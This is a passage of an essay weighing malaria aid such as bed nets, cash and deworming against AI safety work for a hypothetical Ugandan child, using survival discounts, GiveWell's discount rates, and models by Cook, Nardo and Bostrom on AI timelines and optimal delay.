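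Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell’s discount rates*, writes that "extinction matters for someone whose life has been saved". A donor can account for this with a survival discount, which reduces the value of a future benefit by the chance that the person won't live to receive it. Suppose Akello has an even chance of dying in a catastrophe when she is twenty. A year of her life at fifteen keeps its full value, and a year at thirty loses half. A bed net that saves her life as a child gives her years both before and after twenty, so it loses less than half its value.

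### Expected years of life

We can calculate the discount from the six quantities. For simplicity, suppose that malaria either kills Akello almost at once or never does, that a catastrophe can happen only on one date, *T* years from now, and that nothing else kills her before she has lived another *T* + *L* years.

If she survives malaria, she is sure of *T* years. She then gets another *L* years if there is no catastrophe, and the chance of that is 1 − *q*. A child who survives malaria can therefore expect *T* + (1 − *q*)*L* years. Akello's chance of surviving malaria is 1 − *m*, so her expected years of life, if nobody helps, are

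(1 − *m*)[*T* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Aid raises her chance of surviving malaria by *a*, so the gain from aid is

*a*[*T* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

Safety work raises her chance of getting the last *L* years by *s*, but only if malaria hasn't already killed her. The gain from safety is

(1 − *m*)*sL*.

In the earlier example, Akello had a 10 per cent chance of dying in a catastrophe at twenty and would otherwise live to seventy. Based on GiveWell's figures for Uganda, *m* was about 1.3 per cent and *a* about 0.65 percentage points. The net then adds about five months to her expected life. This is an average, since about one child in 150 gains 63 expected years and the others gain nothing. Safety work would add about a year if it lowered *q* by two percentage points, and three months if it lowered *q* by half a point.

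Which option helps Akello more can depend on whether we measure her expected years of life or her chance of reaching old age. If safety work lowered *q* by 0.7 points, it would raise her chance of reaching seventy slightly more than the net would. But it would add four months to her life expectancy, while the net would add five, because the net also protects the years between ages two and twenty.

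If donors pay for both, she gains the sum of the two amounts plus a further *asL*. The extra comes from the chance that a net saves her from malaria and safety work later saves her from the catastrophe, in which case she needed both to live the later years. So each option makes the other more valuable, though not by much when *a* and *s* are small. With the net and the two-point reduction in *q*, the extra is a little over two days.

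The starting risks matter far more, and they affect the two options unequally. If *q* were 90 per cent instead of 10, a child saved from malaria could expect 23 more years instead of 63, and the net would lose almost two-thirds of its value. Malaria reduces the value of safety work by only about 1 per cent, because almost 99 in every 100 children in Akello's position would survive it anyway. The value of aid therefore depends much more on avoiding a catastrophe than the value of safety work depends on aid. The exception would be a place where *m* is very high, such as a district where a famine was going to kill half the children. Safety work would then lose half its value for them.

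### When safety work gives her more

Safety work gives Akello more expected years than aid when (1 − *m*)*sL* is larger than *a*[*T* + (1 − *q*)*L*], which is the same as

*s*/*a* > [*T* + (1 − *q*)*L*] / [(1 − *m*)*L*].

The left side is the reduction from safety work divided by the reduction from aid. The right side is the threshold this ratio has to pass. The table below gives the threshold for a child with a 1 per cent chance of dying of malaria and up to sixty years ahead of her. All the inputs are invented.

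| Years until the possible catastrophe (*T*) | Years she would live after it (*L*) | Chance that it kills her (*q*) | Safety work is better if *s*/*a* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0% | 1.21 |
| 10 | 50 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 10 | 50 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 50 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 58 | 50% | 0.54 |
| 30 | 30 | 50% | 1.52 |

The first row is only a limiting case, since nobody can lower a risk of zero. In the third row, if a net lowers the child's risk by 0.5 percentage points, safety work has to lower *q* by more than 0.35 points to do better than the net. If the catastrophe is 90 per cent likely, 0.15 points is enough.

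The threshold falls as *q* rises because the net is worth less when the child it saves is more likely to die anyway ten years later. The gain from safety work doesn't depend on *q*. Lowering the risk from 90 to 89 per cent protects as many expected years as lowering it from 10 to 9. Curran argued that a high starting risk barely strengthens a person's claim to safety work. A high risk can still make safety work the better choice by weakening the same person's claim to aid.

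An earlier date strengthens the case for safety work because it leaves more years of life to protect after that date and gives a child saved from malaria fewer safe years before it. The case is weaker for older people. Suppose Akello's grandfather, who is seventy, would otherwise live to 82, and the dangerous date is ten years away. He would gain only two years from avoiding the catastrophe. If he has the same 1 per cent risk from malaria and *q* is 50 per cent, then to benefit him equally, safety work has to lower his risk from the catastrophe by more than five times as much as aid lowers his risk from malaria.

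The measure counts every year equally, but Akello's mother might care more about the years when her daughter is a child. If the ten years before the dangerous date counted double, the threshold in the third row would rise from 0.71 to 0.91.

For a young child, the threshold stays between about 0.3 and 1.5 in all these cases. This fivefold range is small compared with the disagreement about *s*. One donation might lower everyone's risk by one in a million, while a very large budget might lower it by a percentage point, 10,000 times as much. So the date of the catastrophe affects which option is better only when *s* and *a* are about the same size.

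### If the catastrophe comes before the disease

A net wears out in about two years, so in Akello's case malaria would nearly always come before any AI catastrophe. Some other aid protects against diseases that come much later. Vaccinating a girl against human papillomavirus, for example, protects her from a cancer that usually develops decades afterwards.

Suppose the disease comes just after the dangerous date. The girl lives her first *T* years whatever the donor does, and her expected life is *T* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)*L*. The gain from safety is still (1 − *m*)*sL*, but the gain from aid shrinks to *a*(1 − *q*)*L*. The threshold becomes (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 1 per cent, the threshold is about 0.91 when *q* is 10 per cent, 0.51 when *q* is 50 per cent and 0.10 when *q* is 90 per cent.

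When a vaccine prevents a disease that would strike after the date of the catastrophe, the survival discount applies to the vaccine's whole benefit. If the catastrophe were certain, the vaccine would be useless, while a net would still give Akello all the years before that date. If the disease would strike long after the date, the threshold falls further, because safety work also protects the years between the two.

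### Fast and slow aid

People who give only to near-term causes also have reason to care about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, because some kinds of aid pay off much sooner than others. AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Tristan Cook made this argument in 2022, dividing projects into fast and slow interventions. Fast ones, such as pain relief medicine, help at once and have little effect afterwards, while slow ones, such as schooling that raises a child's later earnings, go on producing benefits for years. A funder who knew that AGI was one year away, and that its arrival would end the benefits of slow projects, should spend everything on fast ones.

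Nobody is likely to know the date that exactly, so Cook built a model for a funder who has only probabilities. She has a pot of money that earns interest, and each year she chooses how much to spend on each kind of project. Fast spending produces a benefit in the same year. Slow spending adds to a stock of benefits, which gradually wears off. Both kinds have diminishing returns. The model values each year at

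(fast benefit + stock of slow benefits) × chance that AGI has not arrived,

and finds the spending plan with the highest total. It also includes an ordinary discount rate and a chance that the funder gets a year's warning, in which case she spends whatever is left on fast projects.

In Cook's first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The best fast projects do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. When he moves that date to 2030 and changes nothing else, the best plan is to spend more on fast projects. Cook built the model as an illustration and warns that its results are sensitive to its inputs. He also assumes that slow benefits end when AGI arrives, which would be right if AGI killed the recipients but is much less obvious if they survive.

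Aid programmes fall along a range from fast to slow. Cash is towards the fast end, but much of its benefit still comes late. According to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), the extra consumption in years two to ten is 134 per cent of the extra consumption in the first year. So a family gets a little over two-fifths of the benefit in year one and the rest over the following nine years. Deworming is at the slow end. Charities give children pills that kill intestinal worms, and most of the benefit GiveWell counts is higher income once those children are adults.

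Suppose the dangerous date is ten years away, *q* is 50 per cent, and a saved child would live for another sixty years without a catastrophe. Cash keeps all the value that GiveWell counts, because those benefits all arrive before the date. A programme that saves young children keeps 58 per cent of its value, and deworming keeps 50 per cent if its benefits all come after the date. A survival discount therefore reduces the value of nets nearly as much as that of deworming, although nets prevent deaths within two years.

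The risk would have to be high for cash to be the better choice, though. In 2024 GiveWell rated this cash programme 30 to 40 per cent as cost-effective as its marginal funding opportunity, the next-best programme it could fund. If all of that opportunity's value came from saving young children, in proportion to the years they lived, *q* would have to be between about 72 and 84 per cent before cash did more good. The gap has probably narrowed since. GiveWell lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of programmes from 8 to 6 times its benchmark in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). If its marginal opportunity is now a quarter less cost-effective, the range falls to between 56 and 72 per cent.

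Coefficient Giving is spending faster, partly because of AI. It raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects much more money for such programmes in future. Its secondary reason is that advanced AI could make the world far richer if people handle it safely, so poor countries would need less aid later. This is a reason to spend a fixed budget sooner, but not to switch to projects whose benefits arrive quickly. One of Coefficient Giving's recent grants sends vaccination teams to children in the DRC who have had few or no vaccines, and a child whose life they save gets most of the benefit over decades.

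### GiveWell's 4 per cent

GiveWell already discounts some future benefits by 4 per cent a year, so an income gain twenty years away counts for a little under half of what it would count for today. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) built the rate from three parts. It included 1.7 percentage points because people will probably be richer later and gain less from a given proportional rise in income, and 0.9 points because early benefits such as better nutrition can lead to others. The remaining 1.4 points cover "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change prevents the expected benefits.

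In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2022) thinks the 1.4 per cent a year that GiveWell allows for every kind of upheaval together is too low. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world radically. He uses two forecasts from August 2022. The researcher Ajeya Cotra gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2040, and a survey of 738 experts had a median of 2059. If the chance is the same every year until it happens, the first forecast implies 3.8 per cent a year and the second 1.9 per cent. Both are above GiveWell's figure, though they cover only AI.

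Delaney assumes that GiveWell meant most of its 1.4 points to cover other upheavals, so he adds to them instead of replacing them. His rough totals are 7 per cent using Cotra's forecast and 5 per cent using the survey. Deworming charities lose 19 per cent of their estimated cost-effectiveness at the 5 per cent rate and 45 to 46 per cent at the 7 per cent rate. Forecasts with shorter timelines would push the rate much higher. By the same method, an even chance within five years implies 13 per cent a year.

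These changes only slightly lower the estimates for life-saving charities. Joshi found that a discount rate of 5 per cent lowers GiveWell's estimate for AMF by 4.8 per cent, and a rate of 10 per cent lowers it by 14.3 per cent. The same 10 per cent rate cuts the estimate for one deworming charity, the SCI Foundation, from 13.5 times as cost-effective as cash to 4.3 times. The deworming estimate falls more because GiveWell applies its 4 per cent discount rate to later income but, according to its 2020 note, does not discount the benefit of preventing a death. Most of the modelled value of a net campaign is therefore not discounted. Later income now makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the modelled benefits across GiveWell's top charities, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*.

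Joshi calls this treatment arguably inconsistent. A catastrophe that stops a dewormed child from earning more at thirty would also stop a child saved by a bed net from reaching thirty. If GiveWell allows for the first loss, it should also allow for the second. Joshi suggests applying the uncertainty part of the discount rate to each year a saved person would live.

Michael St. Jules objected to Delaney's argument that if powerful AI arrives without causing extinction, it could still take years to have much effect on the poorest countries, and a child saved by a net would still be alive. He suggested discounting life-saving aid only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. Delaney replied that he had been thinking of cases in which the world quickly moves to collapse or to very fast economic growth, and accepted that slower change would weaken his conclusion. Another commenter,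 RobertM, doubted that AI's effects on poor countries could be delayed long enough to make much difference.

St. Jules's distinction seems right for saved lives. If AI made Akello rich, a few extra dollars a month from deworming would mean little to her, but being alive would matter just as much. So GiveWell's full 1.4 per cent is probably the wrong rate for her years of life, because some of the events it covers would leave her alive.

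How much this matters depends on the yearly risk of a lethal catastrophe. Joshi's review includes a quick estimate of 0.1 per cent a year for extinction from AI, based on Toby Ord's figure of 10 per cent over a century. At that rate, a saved child who would otherwise live another sixty years can expect about 58 of them, and the net loses only 3 per cent of its value. At 1 per cent a year, she can expect 45 years and the net loses a quarter of its value. At the full 1.4 per cent, she can expect 40 years. Joshi suspected that the correction might be immaterial, which is fair at 0.1 per cent a year but not at 1 per cent.

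Uncertainty about the discount rate, however, raises the value of distant benefits. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion post to Delaney's argument about AI, proposes that GiveWell use a range of possible rates rather than a single rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent. A benefit forty years away is worth 45 per cent of its face value at the lower rate and 10 per cent at the higher, or about 27 per cent on average. At the midpoint rate of 4 per cent, it is worth 21 per cent. A donor who is unsure whether the danger from AI is large or small should likewise work out the value of the aid in each case and average the results, because averaging the yearly risks first would discount the aid too heavily.

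GiveWell still appears to use a discount rate of 4 per cent. Rethink Priorities reviewed the rate for GiveWell in 2023 and recommended 4.3 per cent, because of faster expected growth in consumption and a small correction to a formula. It recommended keeping the 1.4 points for uncertainty unchanged. By then, according to the review, GiveWell was applying that part of the rate to health benefits too. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (January 2026) still advised GiveWell to move from 4 to 4.3 per cent.

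Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that GiveWell applies its 4 per cent discount rate to proportional increases in consumption, which is equivalent to applying more than 7 per cent to absolute increases. If incomes grow by 3 per cent a year, as GiveWell assumed in 2020, an extra $50 is a smaller share of a person's income each year, so its value falls by about 3 per cent a year before any discount. This explains some of the gap between GiveWell's rate and the World Bank's, which is 10 to 12 per cent according to Joshi.

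### Surviving everything else

Safety work has its own survival discount. If the world avoids an AI catastrophe when Akello is twenty, something else, such as a pandemic or another AI system, could still kill her at thirty. The philosopher David Thorstad generalizes this point in *High risk, low reward*. He argues that a high risk of extinction often makes reducing that risk less valuable, contrary to what many people think, because a world that survives one danger probably won't last long anyway.

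In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent. If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they are, the benefit is *fv*, whatever the starting risk. Removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth only one century of human life.

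Thorstad considers one way to avoid this problem, the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk is high for a few centuries and then falls very low. If humanity survived the dangerous period, it could then expect a long and safe future. He thinks the evidence for this hypothesis is weak.

His argument could undermine a case for safety work that rests on people in later centuries, but it matters much less for people alive now. Suppose Akello would live for fifty years after the dangerous date, in a world with a further 20 per cent risk of extinction per century. She could still expect about 47 of those years. Only a much higher risk would seriously change her prospects. If the risk were 10 per cent per decade, she could expect about 39 years.

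Later risks also reduce the value of the net, since a child saved from malaria faces them too. They reduce it by less, because the net also gives her the years before the date. In the third row of the table, cutting *L* from 50 years to 39 would raise the threshold from 0.71 to about 0.76.

A child whom aid saves from malaria might soon die of something else. Children who nearly die of one disease of poverty are often poor, malnourished or far from a clinic, so they may be more likely than other children to die of another. They may also catch malaria again once their bed net wears out. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) examines whether the charities' programmes keep saving the same children.

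GiveWell takes the example of a million children who get seasonal malaria medicine for five years. In its usual model, the medicine saves 2,500 of them each year, or 12,500 in all. In the worst case, the medicine saves the same 2,500 children every year, so the true total is 80 per cent lower. Some evidence points in that direction. In one Kenyan study, 9.3 per cent of young children who had been in hospital with severe anaemia died within a year of going home, about thirty times the rate GiveWell estimates for children under five in general.

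Even so, GiveWell's best guess is that it overstates the lives saved by only about 10 per cent. Malaria deaths are concentrated in the first year or two of life, so a child who survives them is much safer afterwards. The worst-affected places also change from year to year. GiveWell guesses that about 20 per cent of the children saved in one year were also saved the year before, which gives a total of about 11,100 lives. It also found six studies that followed children who had used nets early in life for more than six years, one of them for 22 years. In all six, the survival advantage lasted, though the samples were small and none of the studies was randomised.

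If the true effect of a net is a tenth smaller than donors assume, safety work needs to achieve a tenth less to match it, which is a small correction. In the worst case, aid would save only a fifth as many lives, and safety work would need to achieve only a fifth as much.

GiveWell is uneasy about going further and valuing a child's life less because the child is likely to die younger. That would make saving a child in Sweden worth more than saving one in Burkina Faso, which would penalise the poorer child twice. A survival discount for an AI catastrophe doesn't raise this problem in the same way, because *q* is the same for both children. But *L* differs, because avoiding the catastrophe gives the Swedish child more years than it gives Akello, as long as Akello remains poor and likely to die younger.

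## If AI goes well for the poor

The calculations so far give Akello at most about seventy years of life, which some people who expect very powerful AI soon think is far too few. If AI cures most diseases and slows ageing, a child who is alive when that happens might live for centuries, in much greater comfort than anyone in Akello's village has today. A child who dies of malaria this year would miss this. The survival discount lowers the value of saving Akello because a catastrophe may kill her later, but the chance of a very good outcome raises it.

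### A child in Zambia or five families in Kenya

Cleo Nardo uses this idea to argue that donors should prefer charities that save lives to charities that raise incomes, unless they expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to be very far off. Nardo compares spending $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from dying of malaria with giving five families in Kenya $1,000 each, about a year's salary. Suppose a donor who ignores AI thinks these are equally good. Nardo thinks the prospect of superintelligence should tip the donor towards saving the child, who may live much longer and better than the donor assumed. The cash improves perhaps a decade of the families' lives, and that decade could be a small part of much longer lives.

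Nardo illustrates this with made-up numbers. In the example, the value of a life is the logarithm of its total welfare, so doubling the total always adds the same value. Without superintelligence, people live for 80 years with one unit of welfare a year. If superintelligence arrives, it arrives in fifty years, and people then live to 1,000 with 1,000 units a year. The cash reaches ten adults and adds one unit a year to each one's welfare until superintelligence arrives.

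| Chance of superintelligence | Benefit of saving the child | Total benefit of the cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 12.2 | 0.0005 |

On these numbers, saving the child does more good once the chance of superintelligence passes about 25 per cent. The true threshold is probably lower, because one year's salary is very unlikely to double a family's welfare for life.

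The cash becomes almost worthless in the last row only because of the logarithm. A family that eats properly this year benefits just as much from the food even if it later becomes extremely rich. But adding up welfare without the logarithm would still not favor cash, because each adult would gain 50 units before superintelligence arrived, while the child would gain about 950,000. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* makes the related point that deworming looks weaker if rapid growth is about to raise incomes anyway.

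One commenter thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone but might greatly extend life if it didn't. Superintelligence could therefore shorten the median life while lengthening the average one, and the commenter wasn't sure what to make of that. Nardo replied that the argument would still be persuasive if there were an 80 per cent chance of extinction, a 10 per cent chance of long and rich lives, and a 10 per cent chance of little change.

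Nardo also considered a harder case, in which superintelligence is one year away and has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone. Nardo imagined choosing between removing a 10 per cent chance of dying of malaria that year and doubling one's own consumption for the year. The chance is 10 per cent because cash would reach ten people for each child saved from malaria. Avoiding malaria seemed better to Nardo, who was pretty uncertain. If the good outcome brings 1,000 years of life, a saved child can expect 11 more years, and ten of those come from the 1 per cent chance that things go well. Without that chance, the donor is choosing between one more year for one child and a much better last year for ten adults, and those options are much closer in value.

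Another commenter suggested that superintelligence could create many happy new people, so the number of happy lives would depend less on saving people now. Nardo answered that we should save children who are alive now even if we could replace them later. That seems right if the comparison covers only people already alive, because creating a happy new person doesn't help a child who has died.

nonn, in *nonn s shortform*, thinks that AI should push donors towards saving older people. A programme that gives four people ten more years each saves as many years as one that gives a child forty, but it delivers them sooner, before AI can upend the world. Hope for a cure for ageing could strengthen this argument. If the cure arrives in nine years, all four older people live to receive it. If it arrives in eleven, only the child does. So a near date for the cure is a reason to save lives now, but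 not especially young ones.

### A thousand more years for Akello

Nardo compares two kinds of aid and leaves out safety work. To bring it in, we can return to Akello and let *L*, the years she would live after the dangerous date, become very large. We can rewrite the threshold that *s*/*a* has to pass, for safety work to give her more expected years than the net, as

*T* / [(1 − *m*)*L*] + (1 − *q*) / (1 − *m*).

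As *L* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*). For someone who might live for a thousand years, the eighteen years before the dangerous date matter little compared with her chance of surviving past it. The net raises that chance by *a*(1 − *q*), and safety work raises it by (1 − *m*)*s*. A long future makes both increases far more valuable, so it does not by itself favour safety work.

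The table below uses the earlier example, in which *T* is 18 years, *q* is 10 per cent, *m* is 1.3 per cent and the net lowers Akello's risk by 0.65 percentage points. Safety work lowers *q* by 0.7 points.

| Years she would live after the date | Gain from the net | Gain from safety work | Reduction in *q* needed to match the net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 months | 4.1 months | 0.83 points |
| A 1 in 10 chance of 1,000, otherwise 50 | 11.6 months | 12.0 months | 0.67 points |
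| 1,000 | 6.0 years | 6.9 years | 0.60 points |

The ranking changes here because the two options were already close. The net would be better in every row if safety work lowered *q* by half a point, and safety work would be better in every row if it lowered *q* by a full point.

A long future matters more when a catastrophe is likely. If *q* were 90 per cent, safety work would need to lower it by 0.30 percentage points to match the net when *L* is 50 years, but by only 0.08 percentage points when *L* is 1,000. At that level of risk, most children saved by a net would die at the dangerous date, so few would reach the long future beyond it.

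Nardo's logarithm makes the net look better again. Suppose the value of Akello's life is the logarithm of its length, and malaria would kill her at three. Even with a thousand years at stake, safety work would have to lower *q* by about 0.91 points, because the difference between dying at three and dying at twenty is so large on that scale. A donor who uses the logarithm to favour nets over cash should also need more convincing before switching from nets to safety work.

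### Risky surgery

Safety work can also change when the good outcome arrives. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom asks what arrival date would be best for people now alive, leaving aside future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during it but will die before long without it.

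In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live if superintelligence is never built. If it is built and goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if each year were also twice as good.

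The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next allows a delay during which safety work lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe at the start and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *h* be a person's yearly death rate before superintelligence and *k* the rate after it. The best delay, in years, is

(1/*r*) ln[*p*(*h* + *r*)/(*h* − *k*)],

or no delay if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is nothing when the starting risk is 5 per cent, eight months when it is 20 per cent, and 9.4 years when it is 50 per cent. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

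Later versions of the model discount future years, let their quality vary, and treat extra years as worth less to someone who already expects many. These changes alter the best delays, but most remain short. Bostrom also argues that researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the dangerous system itself, before anyone deploys it widely. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing, often for months or a few years. He doesn't think the models alone support any particular policy.

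### Old, sick and poor people

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. An old person may not live through a long delay, and a poor person, he thinks, has less to lose and more to gain from a world of abundance.

His formula gives very different results for Akello and her grandfather. Suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety work removes 10 per cent of what remains each year. Without superintelligence, the grandfather can expect to live another 12 years, and his best delay is about fifteen months. Akello can expect another 68 years, so her best delay is almost fourteen years. These figures assume that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant, which is unrealistic for both, but the gap would remain in a more realistic model.

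Bostrom concludes that prioritarianism, the view that benefits for the worst off deserve extra weight, favours an earlier date for advanced AI. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is narrower when he averages the years that people already alive have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't close. He therefore rejects the argument that poor countries, which have many more children than old people, would as a whole prefer a longer delay.

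His claim that poor people have less to lose is less convincing. Akello's mother could reasonably say that her daughter has as much to lose as anyone. The claim depends on valuing a year of a poor person's life less than a year of a comfortable person's. By the same reasoning, a bed net for Akello would be worth less than an equally effective one for a rich child, a result that already troubles GiveWell.

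The case for an early date also weakens if years beyond about seventy add little to a person's life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best delay significantly longer, since the young could lose the ordinary lifespan that the old have already had. He rejects it because people who stayed healthy, with their friends and families still around, would have good reason to want more years. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

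Some readers objected to the whole approach. One pointed out that the calculation leaves out people's concern for their children's futures and for the world not ending. Another wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think people now alive are all that matters, but that their interests may be one part of a more plausible view. Those interests are the relevant part for someone who asks only what is good for aid recipients.

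### What a delay would cost

A successful campaign for a long pause in AI development would delay any good AI might do as well as the danger, while better training methods or tests need not delay either.

By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved some of them, delaying it by a year means those people die. Many would be old people in rich countries, but some would be poor people with tuberculosis, cancer or a failing heart whom no doctor can treat today.

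We can estimate how much safer a delay would have to make AI. Suppose that *q* is 10 per cent and that a good outcome would last so long that all that matters is living to see it. Akello's grandfather has about a 1 in 12 chance of dying in any year, so a one-year delay would have to lower *q* by about 8 percentage points before it improved his chances of seeing that outcome. Akello has a 1 in 68 chance of dying each year, so the delay would have to lower *q* by about 1.3 points for her. The reduction needed would be even smaller during her later childhood, when few children die.

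So the programme in the earlier example, which lowers *q* by 0.7 points, would be bad for both of them if it delayed superintelligence by a year, but good for both if it caused no delay.

Safety work might even bring the launch date forward. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, regular safety tests cut the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because a developer who sees good results can launch sooner. The average risk at launch rose slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, but people still did better overall. In other scenarios, the tests made the pause longer and the launch safer.

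A delay can also fail to make anyone safer, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when the pause ends. Akello's grandfather could then lose his chance of a cure while Akello faces a greater danger than before.

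### What funders are doing

Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion mainly because it expected many new donors, and only secondarily because of AI. It believes donors do the most good by spreading their spending over time, so that each year's best opportunities get funded. If many new donors are coming, lives are cheaper to save now than they will be later. In July it called the increase a "one-off surge" and warned that the expected money depended on extremely volatile assets and might never appear.

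Four months later it committed another $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria, which brought the total for the three years to $4.5 billion (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Reid describes the reasoning as largely the same as in July, but the two reasons given for speeding up are the expected growth in funding and the time charities need to expand, not AI.

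Coefficient Giving's reason to hurry is that AI may reduce how much help the poor need later, while Nardo's is that someone saved now may live much longer because of AI. Both reasons support spending on malaria soon, but neither is a basis for deciding how to divide money between malaria and safety work.

Individual donors have reached similar conclusions. ScienceMon, a biologist, reasons in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) that if superintelligence goes horribly, there will be nobody to help in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need much help. Either way, it seems better to give to global health now.

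Large funders may have better options than spending faster on aid. Tristan Cook argued that funders of near-term causes should spend faster if AGI is close. Jackson Wagner replied to him in *neartermists should consider agi timelines in their spending* that a funder who did this instead of trying to shape or prepare for the coming changes "almost seems like parody". Wagner later told ScienceMon that he meant giant donors and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. He also suggested work that falls between ordinary aid and AI safety, such as lobbying for new medical treatments to reach people in poor countries quickly.

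Coefficient Giving has begun to pay for work of this kind. Its *Request for Proposals* offers $10–30 million for projects on global health in a world that AI has transformed. Its suggestions include preparing clinical trial sites and regulators in poor countries, and designing an international institution to bring the benefits of AI to the global poor. It also suggests research into whether donors should change how much weight they give to health relative to income, which is close to Nardo's question.

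The call does not cover work focused mainly on extinction risk, which belongs to a separate fund for transformative AI (Mousa 2026, *Coefficient Giving RFP*). A study of whether preventing a catastrophe is one of the best ways to help aid recipients would not fit neatly into either the call or the fund.

Coefficient Giving also invests in some companies that work on AI safety or protection against biological threats. It will now normally donate any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy independent, since neither it nor its main funding partner would then profit from the companies. The gift is not evidence of when AI will arrive or how well it will go.

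The shares won't produce cash for some time, so they cannot pay for Akello's net. They will probably be worth most if AI companies prosper, and nothing if a catastrophe kills everyone. That makes them most useful to the charity in a future where AI has made some people very rich but children still die of malaria.

### Would the gains reach Akello?

Malaria gives some reason to doubt that the gains would spread quickly. A bed net in the Democratic Republic of the Congo costs about $3, and doctors have had effective drugs for years. Yet more people died of malaria in 2024 than in 2015, as Reid points out. Existing tools could have prevented most of these deaths if there had been enough money, working clinics and people to deliver them.

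Coefficient Giving expects AI to speed up drug design much more than laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. If AI produces decades' worth of biological discoveries in a few years, poor patients may still have to wait for treatments to be approved and delivered. Bostrom also doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and then reach many people.

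A much richer world could remove some of these obstacles. The extra $4 to $5 billion that the Against Malaria Foundation says it could use would be trivial if AI multiplied the world's income several times. Superintelligence might also find a cheap, simple treatment that hardly needs clinics. But someone would still have to choose to pay for the nets or the treatment, and rich countries can already afford far more nets than they buy.

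Growth might also fail to reach Akello's country, or harm it. Coefficient Giving warns that factories could move back to rich countries and that AI could take over the call-centre and software work that some poorer countries sell abroad. Their governments would then collect less tax from wages and have less to spend on health. CalebMaresca, replying to ScienceMon, worried that AI could replace almost all human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings. If that happened, people would need a donor's help more in 2040 than they do now, which would be a reason to save money to give later.

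Some of the new wealth may reach poor people as gifts. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares in it. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund, if stockholders approve. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might explore large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts, but it makes no promise to people in poor countries.

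AI tools are already part of some aid programmes. The Gates Foundation is committing at least $1 billion over two years to tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). But its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

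If the gains never reached Akello, *L* would stay at about fifty years, and she would have no reason to accept any extra risk of catastrophe for an earlier launch. Bostrom's simplest model has the same result, because someone whose life becomes neither longer nor better gains nothing to offset the risk. Cash for the Kenyan families would also keep its full value.

Slow progress would be less of a problem for her than for her grandfather. If superintelligence arrived when she was twenty and its treatments took another thirty years to reach Uganda, he would have died decades before they came. She would be fifty and could still gain centuries of life, provided she survived those thirty years with ordinary medicine.

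## One person with a stake in both options

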